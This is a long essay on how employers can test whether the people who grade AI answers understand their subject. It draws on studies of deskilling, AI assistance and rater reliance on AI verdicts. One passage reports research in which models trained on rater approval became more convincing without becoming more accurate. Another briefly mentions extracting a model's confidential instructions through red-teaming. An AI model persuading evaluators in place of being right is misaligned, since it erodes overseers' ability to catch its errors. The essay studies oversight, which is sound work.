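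The case is harder when the evaluator relies on an AI system whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the system under evaluation. If that AI system approves 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, its verdict is as valuable as the competent evaluator's, and the hospital can use it. But the AI system is then doing the evaluation, so the hospital should test that system directly. If the hospital believes it has a human opinion and an AI opinion when one is a copy of the other, it will count the same evidence twice.

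### Does checking take less knowledge than producing?

One might object that an evaluator doesn't need to understand a subject as well as someone who works in it. Diners can tell that a soup is too salty without being able to cook. Finding the prime factors of a large number takes much longer than checking them by multiplication. Many people therefore expect AI systems to produce the work and people with less expertise to check it.

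Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper about how universities should teach and examine mathematics, argues that this works for some checks and not for others. A *bounded* check confirms an answer cheaply, without reconstructing the work behind it. Osano's example is the matrix

A = [2 1; 1 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it, and the *eigenvalue* is the factor by which it does so. Suppose an AI system reports that (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. Multiplying gives

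A(1, −1) = (2 − 1, 1 − 2) = (1, −1)

The matrix leaves this vector unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 1 and the AI system's answer is wrong. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 3 is (1, 1), since A(1, 1) = (3, 3).

Osano is not quite consistent about how much knowledge it takes to check a result. The paper first states that a student who could not have produced a result can still confirm it with a bounded check, but later that a student who could not construct the eigenvectors "cannot run this check". The first statement is better, because anyone who can multiply a matrix by a vector can run the check after a minute's instruction, while learning to find eigenvectors takes most students a few lectures.

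Even a bounded check can miss errors it doesn't test for. The eigenvalues of a matrix always add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, here 4, and multiply to give its determinant, here 3. The AI system's eigenvalues, 1 and 3, satisfy both conditions. An evaluator who relied on those two tests would approve the answer, although it pairs an eigenvalue with the wrong vector.

Osano's other example has no such check. A lake contains P tonnes of fish, the stock would grow to K tonnes if left alone, r is its natural growth rate, and people catch H tonnes a year. A standard model is

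dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K) − H

The stock grows fastest when it is at K/2. Its growth there is rK/4, so no larger catch can be sustained. If K is 10,000 tonnes and r is 0.4 a year, the maximum is 1,000 tonnes a year. An AI system is asked what catch is sustainable and answers "1,000 tonnes a year".

The algebra is correct, but the advice is dangerous. With a catch of 1,000 tonnes, a stock of 5,000 tonnes can only just replace itself. One bad year would push the stock below that level, where fish are caught faster than they are replaced, and it would shrink to nothing. If the true growth rate is 0.36 instead of 0.4, the lake can produce at most 900 tonnes, and a catch of 1,000 will eventually empty it whatever the starting stock. With a catch of 800 tonnes and a growth rate of 0.4, the stock would settle at about 7,200 tonnes and would collapse only if something drove it below about 2,800. A good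 answer would give a range well below 1,000 tonnes and include its assumptions.

Substitution doesn't expose this mistake. The evaluator must ask whether the model suits the lake, how well anyone knows r and K, and what happens if the estimates are off. Osano concludes that such *unbounded* checks require about as much skill as producing the answer, and sometimes more, because a convincing mistake is easier to avoid than to spot in someone else's work. In support, Osano cites a study by Selden and Selden in which undergraduates judged whether purported proofs were valid. Their accuracy could be poor, and they sometimes relied on a proof's format or symbols instead of its logic.

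That study is evidence that checking is difficult for beginners, not that it is as difficult as producing. Osano describes the wider argument as an untested theoretical proposal, and its strong version goes too far, because people can often show that something is wrong without being able to fix it. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n holds from 0 to 39 but fails at n = 40, where the result is 1,681, or 41 × 41. A schoolchild can confirm that counterexample, which is enough to reject the claim, though no number of successful cases would be enough to approve it.

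Any careful reader can reject an AI's answer that recommends a drug dose above the maximum printed on the packet. To approve a dose, the evaluator has to be satisfied that nothing about the patient makes it unsafe, and no list of quick checks guarantees that. Less knowledgeable evaluators can therefore do useful work if their employer acts on their rejections but doesn't take their approvals as proof that an answer is correct.

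In the drug example, it takes knowledge of pharmacology to decide that the dose must be adjusted for the kidneys. Once someone has decided that, the sum 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 is a bounded check that the dermatologist, the clerk or the copyist could carry out. An expert can sometimes make the decision in advance and write it into a rubric for people who know less to apply. This works as long as the expert has foreseen the kinds of error the AI system will make.

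As AI systems improve, fewer of their mistakes will probably be the kind that a bounded check exposes. Suppose two thirds of a model's errors are obvious and the rest are plausible, and an evaluator approves 5% of the obvious errors and 50% of the plausible ones. She approves 20% of wrong answers, as the competent evaluator above did. The model is wrong 10% of the time, but the answers she approves are wrong 2.3% of the time. The developer then fixes all the obvious errors. The model is now wrong 3.3% of the time, and the answers she approves are wrong 1.8% of the time. Her knowledge hasn't changed, but her approval now reduces the chance of an error by less than half, down from more than three quarters.

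### Is understanding more than a set of abilities?

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists several accounts, including knowledge of causes, a kind of know-how, a grasp of explanations, and knowledge whose parts are well connected. According to Hills, grasping why something is so involves having abilities like those in the table above, which a person doesn't gain by hearing the reason from someone else.

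In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa (2017) objects that this is too narrow. Sliwa argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much to it. Someone who has been betrayed may understand what is wrong with betrayal in a way that a person who can recite the arguments does not. There may be a parallel in medicine, where a nurse who has watched patients deteriorate from an overdose may recognise danger in an answer before she can explain it, so a test made up entirely of explanations would underrate her.

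On Sliwa's view, understanding consists of enough knowledge about why something is so and why the alternatives are not, so a sufficiently thorough teacher, possibly an AI system, could pass it on in words. An evaluator who learned pharmacology from a chatbot could then understand it as well as one who learned from a professor, as long as the chatbot was right. On Hills's account, she would first have to do some work of her own, until she could apply the reasons to new cases. Neither view disqualifies an evaluator for having learned from an AI system, but if she learned from the system she now evaluates, she may have learned its mistakes too.

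Sullivan, in *Understanding*, accepts that understanding includes abilities such as constructing explanations and drawing conclusions, but denies that this makes it a form of know-how, like riding a bicycle. In Sullivan's view, ordinary factual knowledge involves the same kind of mental abilities. This dispute matters less for choosing evaluators than the one about experience, because either way evaluators have to show these abilities on questions about the subject, which people who talk fluently about a task can't always do.

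A test can measure only the abilities, because an examiner sees only what a person does, such as giving verdicts, finding errors, offering reasons and solving new cases. Some philosophers describe understanding as the experience of suddenly seeing how facts connect. If two people would answer every possible question the same way, but only one of them had this experience, no test could distinguish them. They would also grade AI answers identically, so an employer would have no reason to prefer one of them. If the experience did change how someone graded, the difference would be an ability that an examiner could test for.

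Real tests contain only a small sample of the possible questions, though. Two people can give the same answers to all 20 questions on a test and differ on a twenty-first, if one has learned a rule that happens to work for the first 20. The dermatologist's rule, that the standard adult dose is safe, works for every patient with healthy kidneys.

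## Can an evaluator do good work without understanding it?

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that people hired to improve OpenAI's models by rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. Two of the three said that employers had dismissed people for using AI. One said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which is too vague to show how common the practice is.

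The written rules also forbid AI use by contractors who review other contractors' work. The ban covers the writing aid Grammarly and AI translation. It also covers software that claims to detect AI-written text, on the grounds that such software is unreliable. Reviewers look instead for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. They are not allowed to tell a contractor what made them suspicious, because that would help people hide their AI use.

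Two of the people Cox interviewed worked for Mercor. The company told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models on projects, and that it removes experts once it confirms they used AI to complete a task. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the story.

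The dismissals are evidence that people broke a rule, but they don't show how much those people understood. A chemist who writes a sound critique in Polish and has an AI system translate it breaks the same rule as someone who copies a critique from one. One contractor who admitted using AI said they had "just needed a little boost", which could describe either kind of use.

Reviewers who judge by patterns will also suspect some people who did their own work. Suppose 10% of contractors use AI, and reviewers suspect 70% of those who do and 5% of those who don't. Of every 1,000 contractors, reviewers would suspect 70 who used AI and 45 who didn't, so about four in ten suspects would be innocent. An expert who works quickly because the task is easy for her is especially likely to be wrongly suspected.

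A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or picked the worst one on purpose. Deliberately picking the worst answer requires recognising it, so this person may have understood the work well. Understanding the work doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will do it well. AI systems also now make it possible for evaluators to hand in good work that they don't understand.

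An evaluator who never knew the subject can do good work with AI help, which hides their ignorance. AI help may also keep people from learning a subject or weaken what they already know. An employer can expose ignorance with one test taken without AI, but would have to repeat the test to notice a decline.

### Better work, less learning

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports randomised experiments in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar library of ready-made code, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz unaided. According to a summary published by Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner on average, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

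The gap in scores was widest on debugging, or working out why code fails. Someone who evaluates AI-written code needs this skill most. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* also reports that developers who handed over the whole coding task became somewhat more productive, so a manager who looked only at output might have preferred them. Screen recordings linked this kind of delegation to poorer learning, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the developers chose how to use the assistant. Those who delegated everything may have been less interested in learning to begin with.

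AI help can make people's work a misleading sign of what they know, even when it does no harm to their learning. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4. But when they later answered questions without it, they knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources.

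The same problem affects track records. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help in the second. In the final phase, which allowed no help, those who had asked for it solved 3.42 items a minute, while those who hadn't solved 3.86. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, so the AI may not have caused the difference. But scores earned with AI help consistently overstated how well people then did alone, so an employer who hired based on those scores would be misled whatever the cause.

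*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In one, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They took the AI away without warning for the last three problems. On those, the group that had been given GPT-5 solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 73% and skipped 11%.

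Part of that gap came from a flaw in the screening. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems or failed an attention check. This removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, presumably because weak participants with AI could copy enough answers to stay in. The researchers had the same problem as the employer, because their entrance test allowed AI help and let through people who couldn't do fractions.

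They repeated the experiment with 667 people, whom they first screened on three unaided problems. They excluded similar shares of both groups, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipped problems no longer was. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* summarises the experiments with an effect of about −0.42 standard deviations, which matches the flawed earlier experiment. The better-controlled repeat found −0.19.

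Participants in the second experiment also reported how they had used the AI.

| Reported use of the AI | Share of AI group | Unaided problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
| Control group, no AI available | – | 77% |

All four groups did about equally well on the three problems at the start, but people who ignored an available AI were probably keener than average, which would explain why they beat the control group. A randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics, which Trattner also describes, provides evidence that the kind of help matters. Students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam than students who practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this.

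AI help can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group was allowed to use AI. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a supervised test without AI. The group that had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later the advantage was still 5.1 points.

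More students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, so some of the gain may come from cheating. Another version of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* excludes rule-breakers in three different ways and finds gains between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, compared with the original 0.27. Each test also had only five questions.

The students had good reason to learn, because they knew that a test was coming and that their pay depended on it. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain ideas. Liu and colleagues paid participants the same whatever they scored and didn't warn them that they would lose access to the AI. Evaluators on piece rates are more like Liu's participants, because they are paid for each verdict they finish and nobody tests them on the subject afterwards.

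It may be impossible to tell from someone's work whether they learned from AI or merely copied it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website where nobody enforces a ban on AI, and compared their practice records with results from contests that prohibit it. The findings were consistent with AI-free contests letting through people who use AI to support their practice and stopping those who use it to avoid practising. The study was observational, so it can't establish that the contests had this effect.

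### Do experts lose what they know?

Learners who rely on AI may never acquire a skill, but most evaluators are supposed to have it already. The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others.

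The study covered only examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5.

The study compared two periods that differed in more than the software. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The association remained after adjusting for age and sex, but that adjustment can't account for differences nobody recorded. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation and other changes over time as possible explanations, and an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also warned against blaming the AI alone. The number of advanced adenomas found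 per examination hardly changed.

A later trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with detection software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using the software and 27.2% after they stopped. The odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12, so a modest loss of skill is still possible. The Polish study's estimate, an odds ratio of 0.69, falls outside that interval, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. An editorial on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also calls that study's results reassuring.

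Spotting a polyp on a screen is very different from judging an argument about virology. The closest evidence on judging claims is a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, which Trattner summarises. People judged claims better while talking with an AI system, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell during the study. There was no comparison group, so boredom could have caused the decline.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) takes the much firmer view that prolonged use of AI wears down the abilities people need to oversee it. It draws on Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. That is plausible for evaluators who stop checking answers for themselves. But the paper reviews other people's research and presents no new data, and the colonoscopy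 results show how unsettled that research is. The evidence that AI help hides gaps in people's knowledge is much stronger than the evidence that it destroys expertise.

### Raters who see an AI's answer

An evaluator who knows the subject can still be swayed by an AI system's opinion. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 people recruited online. The questions came from nine existing collections, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. On a set of questions the model was least sure about, some participants saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

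These suggestions raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Where the model's own answer was right, accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.213). The model was right on 37.7% of these questions, so the overall gain breaks down as

0.377 × 17.4 + 0.623 × 5.3 ≈ 6.6 + 3.3 = 9.9 points

About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the minority of questions that the model had already answered correctly. People with the suggestions did barely better than the model alone.

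Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but participants' accuracy rose slightly with suggestions even where the model was wrong, perhaps because its second suggestion was sometimes right. Participants were much better at accepting good suggestions than at correcting bad ones. However, they were laypeople answering questions that many specialists get wrong, and experts might have corrected more of the bad suggestions.

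Other research has found direct harm. In an experiment by Shaw and Nave that Trattner cites, AI advice raised accuracy by about 25 points when it was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. If the advice is right with probability p, the average change in accuracy is

25p − 15(1 − p)

People gain on average whenever the assistant is right more than 37.5% of the time. If the effects stayed the same for an assistant that is right 90% of the time, people would gain 21 points on average but still do 15 points worse on the 10% of cases it gets wrong. An evaluator's overall score could therefore rise a lot while she became worse at noticing the assistant's mistakes.

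How an assistant presents its help matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people recruited online to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI system searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. For the harder sentences, separate groups of raters saw different parts of this output, and one group saw none.

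On the 280 sentences where the AI system was least confident, seeing only its search results and quotations helped raters when its verdict was correct. They were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time and unaided raters 61.5%, a difference that could be chance. Raters who also saw the system's reasoning and verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Another group saw the system's arguments for both verdicts, which neither helped nor hurt.

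These effects changed as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence now made raters significantly worse on the difficult sentences. Some of the rise in accuracy may have come from weaker raters dropping out. Either way, an assistant that helps beginners can make more capable raters less accurate, so an employer can't assume that a tool tested on novices will suit its experts.

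Training on people's ratings can make the problem worse. In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported that models trained to please human evaluators with limited time became better at convincing them without being right more often. The training also rewarded mistakes that evaluators failed to notice, so this could happen without any intent to deceive. Mitchell and colleagues describe how poor oversight could reinforce itself through its effect on training. One proposed remedy is to use AI critics, which point out flaws in another model's work. Jain and colleagues note that one critic, CriticGPT, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

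### Should employers qualify the team instead?

None of this necessarily justifies banning AI from evaluation. Evaluators who are allowed AI help at work may be more accurate with it, and an employer cares about the accuracy of the verdict. On this view, testing a grader without her AI assistant is as artificial as testing a pharmacist without a drug handbook. The employer should test the person and the AI system together, and accept the pair if it does well.

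Jain and colleagues provide the best evidence for this position. Their AI system alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote of unaided raters judged 80.6% correctly. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the researchers accepted the AI's verdict where it was confident and used the raters' majority vote on the remaining 280 sentences. It reached 91.3% when the raters also saw the AI's search results and quotations. That is about 29% fewer errors than the AI made alone, even though the raters were less accurate than the AI overall.

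It worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to where it was likely to be wrong. On the 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority answer of the assisted raters was right 84.5% of the time.

Xu and colleagues tried a similar method on their wider range of questions and gained almost nothing. The AI alone scored 68.9% and the best combination 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. The AI was wrong and the majority of people right on only 8.9% of questions. The majority was therefore right on about 29% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with about 60% of those it got right. The model's confidence was little help in finding the questions where people could improve on its answers. On questions about detecting deception, it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

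So a team can beat its members only if the person is right in a useful number of cases where the AI is wrong, and the team can find those cases. The first condition fails if the person and the AI make the same mistakes, however confident anyone is in the AI's verdict. Suppose a hospital's model gives 100 wrong answers about drug doses, and a grader working alone would catch 60 of them. The hospital gives her an AI assistant and rejects any answer that either of them objects to. The table shows how many wrong answers would get through, assuming that she misses 40% of the errors the assistant catches and 40% of those it misses.

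| | Assistant misses 20 errors | Assistant shares the model's weaknesses and misses 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader judges before seeing the assistant's verdict | 8 | 28 |
| Grader always follows the assistant | 20 | 70 |

Assistance can help a grader, who misses half as many errors when she follows the better assistant as she would alone. If she follows the other assistant, she misses 70 errors instead of 40. Judging each answer herself first reduces the number of missed errors in both columns. The figures in the top row are optimistic, because errors the assistant misses are often hard for people to catch too. Rejecting an answer whenever she or the assistant thinks it is wrong also means rejecting more correct answers.

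An employer who tests a person working with an AI assistant has to compare the team's score with the scores that the person and the assistant each get alone. If the team and the assistant get the same score, the person may be contributing nothing. The employer also needs to look separately at cases where the assistant is wrong. The result applies only to that person using that version of the assistant, with the assistant showing the same information, so it no longer applies if the company that makes the assistant replaces the model behind it.

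How much an evaluator's understanding matters depends on their role. A red-teamer who uses AI to get a model to reveal its confidential instructions has found a real weakness, which anyone can confirm by repeating the attack. Someone who writes an answer key with AI help may put the assistant's mistakes into the key. When an employer hires someone to catch the mistakes that AI systems share, a team test with few such mistakes provides very little evidence of whether that person can do the job.

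## Which tasks reveal whether an evaluator understands?

A task can distinguish a competent grader from one who copies answers only if the two would do it differently. Ordinary grading is seldom such a task, because most of the model's answers are right and a grader can approve them without understanding them. An employer can instead remove access to the AI system, set problems that memorised answers don't fit, or plant errors in the work and count how many the grader finds. The details of the design matter because knowledgeable people can still do badly on any of these tasks and ignorant people can do well.

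### Unaided tests

An unaided score means more when the employer can compare it with the same person's score with AI help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a protocol for similar comparisons among people who check factual claims. Everyone starts with a test without AI. The protocol then randomly assigns each person to practise with an AI system that gives its verdict first, with one that shows evidence and waits for the person's own judgement, without AI, or not at all. Those who practised with AI then judge new claims, with random assignment deciding whether they have the AI system for each one. One or two weeks later, everyone judges another set of new claims without AI.

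The protocol has two measures. *Tool-removal cost* concerns the test straight after practice:

tool-removal cost = average accuracy with the AI system − average accuracy without it

The *epistemic transfer effect* concerns the later test, which nobody takes with AI:

epistemic transfer effect = average accuracy after AI practice − average accuracy after some other activity

In Trattner's hypothetical example, people later score 70% if they practised with AI, 70% if they practised without it and 60% if they did not practise. Practising with AI has a transfer effect of 10 points compared with no practice and zero compared with ordinary practice. If people also score 20 points higher whenever they have the AI system, Trattner calls the result "verification on loan", because the extra accuracy disappears when the system is taken away.

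The transfer effect helps an employer choose a way to train people. To choose the people themselves, the hospital needs something closer to the tool-removal cost, measured on matched lists:

1. Collect 80 answers that specialists have already checked, half right and half wrong, and divide them into two lists of similar subject and difficulty.
2. Give half the graders the first list with an AI system and the second without. Do the reverse for the other half, and vary which condition comes first.
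3. Decide which other aids to allow, such as a drug handbook, and allow the same ones both times.
4. Supervise the part without AI, and reveal no correct answers until the grader has finished both lists.

Trattner shows that task order matters, using a study of 552 American adults who checked health claims. After ten practice claims, everyone in the two AI groups judged four new claims with the assistant and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in one group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the other. Losing the assistant may explain most of the drop, but people were also more tired by the end, and the assisted claims always came first. The assistant was also always right, so the study didn't test how people cope with one that makes mistakes.

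Trattner's measures are averages over many people and are much less precise for one person. Suppose a grader gets 36 of 40 answers right with AI and 28 of 40 without. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 37.

The difference between a grader's scores with and without AI is also easy to misread. Someone who ignores the AI system will have a difference of zero, however well or badly they grade. A pharmacologist who scores 85% alone and 95% with AI has gained something from a good tool, while a copyist who scores 50% alone and 90% with AI was guessing without it. The hospital should therefore look first at the unaided score, then use the difference to see how much of a grader's usual performance comes from the tool.

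#### Does an unaided score predict work with tools?

Graders will normally have tools at work, so an employer might reasonably ask why their performance without tools matters. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on this question. In the study, 132 people worked on logic puzzles that required putting six objects in order. Participants worked alone for eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without optional AI help, then alone again for eight minutes. Participants in one group could accept a small penalty to learn the correct positions of three objects.

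People in that group who had done well alone at the start tended to ask for help later, less often and more selectively than those who had done poorly. In the last phase, the stronger half of the group placed 5.19 objects correctly per minute and the weaker half 2.63. Among people who never had AI, the figures were 4.82 and 3.36. The first unaided score therefore gave some indication of both how people would use the tool and how they would perform afterwards without it. Weaker participants also rated their ability more highly when they had AI, which is a reason not to rely on graders' own estimates of what they could do alone.

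The AI help in Wu and colleagues' experiment was always correct, so they have no evidence on whether people who score well alone catch more of an assistant's mistakes, which is what someone hiring a grader most needs to know. They probably do, since a person can hardly overrule a wrong verdict without some other source of knowledge. But an expert who could have found a mistake may still accept the assistant's verdict because she is busy or because the assistant is usually right.

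A score earned without reference material may also predict the work poorly. Trattner distinguishes a test with no outside resources from one that allows ordinary sources but no AI, because they measure different abilities. Good prescribers look up drug doses, so the hospital's test on doses should allow ordinary sources.

#### Passing and failing for the wrong reasons

A person can pass an unaided test without understanding the subject by cheating, with a hidden phone or leaked questions, but also honestly, by memorising standard cases. Osano cites Bergqvist's finding that students could solve most of the university mathematics exam tasks she studied by imitating familiar solutions. A grader who has memorised twenty common drug doses could pass a test in the same way, and keeping AI out of the room would not prevent it.

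Knowledgeable people can fail unaided tests because they work slowly or are nervous. A chemist who writes in Polish and translates her critiques with AI may do badly on a test in English. If the job allows translation, the employer could test her in Polish to assess her chemistry instead of her English.

### Transfer problems

A *transfer problem* requires a person to apply a principle they know in a form they haven't practised. Usually, some of the problems in a set look alike but need different principles, while others look different but need the same one. Someone who goes by appearance will make predictable mistakes.

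The classic experiment used physics problems and is reported in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981). Eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics sorted 24 textbook problems, each on its own card, by how they would solve them. They had no pencil or paper, so they could not work out the answers first.

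Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, and both sorted the cards in nearly the same way when they repeated the task, but they grouped different problems together. All eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating discs, and seven paired two about blocks on a slope. Six of the eight doctoral students paired problems that looked different but could both be solved with the conservation of energy. The doctoral students also took longer, 18 minutes compared with 12, so selecting for speed would have favored the undergraduates.

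Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems that varied the objects involved independently of the physical laws needed to solve them. Two of these were phrased in terms of energy, but solving them depended mainly on the conservation of momentum. A student who had taken one course labelled both "Conservation of Energy". A physics professor sorted 19 of the 20 problems as the researchers expected, and a graduate student sorted 16 that way.

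Later work makes sorting look less reliable as a way to identify experts. In *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (Mason and Singh, 2016), professors, graduate students and three introductory classes, each with more than a hundred students, sorted 25 problems in a similar exercise. Only seven of the original problems could be included, because the rest had been lost, and those seven turned out to be harder than average. Many students in the calculus-based introductory course sorted about as well as graduate students. The eight volunteers in the 1981 experiment were too few to show how widely students in the same class differ. The average difference that experiment found between experts and novices may therefore be real but too small to classify an individual.

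#### Transfer problems for graders of drug doses

The hospital could write cases that combine each type of drug and patient description with each way the body removes the drug. In each of the invented cases below, a model has recommended the usual adult dose. The patient's liver works normally and removes whatever share of the drug the kidneys don't.

| Drug | Share removed by kidneys | Patient | Rate of clearance, compared with normal | Is the usual dose right? |
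|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic 1 | 90% | Known kidney disease, kidneys at 25% | 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.325 | No, reduce by about two thirds |
| Antibiotic 2 | 10% | Same patient | 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.925 | Roughly |
| Heart drug 1 | 90% | Aged 85, no diagnosis, laboratory result shows kidneys at 40% | 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.46 | No, reduce by about half |
| Heart drug 2 | 10% | Same patient | 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.94 | Roughly |

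A grader who follows the dermatologist's rule, that the standard dose is safe, gets the second and fourth cases right. One who has learned to reduce the dose for anyone diagnosed with kidney disease gets the first and fourth right. Both score two out of four, but their mistakes show which rule each follows. The third case also tests whether a grader notices what matters, because the only warning is a number in a laboratory report.

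Trattner's protocol sorts new problems by how much they differ from familiar ones. *Near* transfer problems involve similar claims and similar evidence, *intermediate* ones involve the same field but a different kind of evidence, and *far* ones involve a different field. Near and intermediate problems suit the hospital best, because far transfer probably depends more on general reasoning than on pharmacology. A grader who can't apply the idea of clearance to fish stocks may still be excellent at grading answers about drugs.

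#### Concept inventories

A *concept inventory* is a multiple-choice test whose wrong answers match mistakes that people commonly make. The best known is the *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992), whose questions need almost no calculation. For example, many people believe a heavy truck exerts the greater force when it hits a small car. The forces are equal, but the car fares worse because it is lighter.

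Hestenes and colleagues linked the wrong answers to 28 such beliefs. They report that most physics professors first think the questions are too trivial to reveal anything, and are then shocked by their own students' scores. In regular physics classes at Arizona high schools, 612 students averaged 27% before the course and 48% after it. Students in a regular Harvard class averaged 77% after theirs. Hestenes and colleagues regard 80% as the threshold for thinking consistently in Newton's terms.

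The averages published in 1992 don't establish that the Inventory exposes students who can calculate but not explain, though it has a reputation for doing so. The Harvard class scored lower on a separate problem-solving test (66%) than on the Inventory, as did most other classes that took both. The tests may have differed in difficulty, so the averages can't show how many students could calculate but not explain, or the reverse.

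In interviews with 16 graduate students, only two really understood why objects float. About a third of the others could state Archimedes' principle but did not know that the upward force comes from a difference in pressure. An examiner who asked only for the principle would have passed these students.

Eight of the 18 teachers in the Arizona project had a degree in physics or a master's in science education with a lot of physics, but 14 scored above 80% on a related test of mechanics. At least six teachers therefore scored above 80% without such a degree. Requiring one would have excluded them, just as requiring a medical licence excludes the pharmacologist.

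An examiner learns more from wrong answers on a concept inventory than from right ones, because each wrong answer points to a particular belief. People who lack the right concept sometimes answer correctly, and people who have it sometimes slip, so Hestenes and colleagues warn against reading much into a single question. An inventory for drug graders would need several questions on each common mistake. It would also need protection from leaks, since multiple-choice answers are easy to memorise. PhysPort, a website that supplies physics teachers with tests, restricts downloads of the Force Concept Inventory.

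#### When an AI system supplies the answers

Concept inventories rely on people misunderstanding things in a limited number of ways. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, put this assumption in mathematical form. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept, and let f be the interpretation that a particular person has. A set of questions S is a *keystone* if, for every interpretation that a human might have,

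f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

A person who misunderstands the concept will get at least one question in S wrong. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few questions are enough to find it. An AI system might misunderstand the concept in a way that no human does, so it could answer every question in S correctly and still get the concept wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages.

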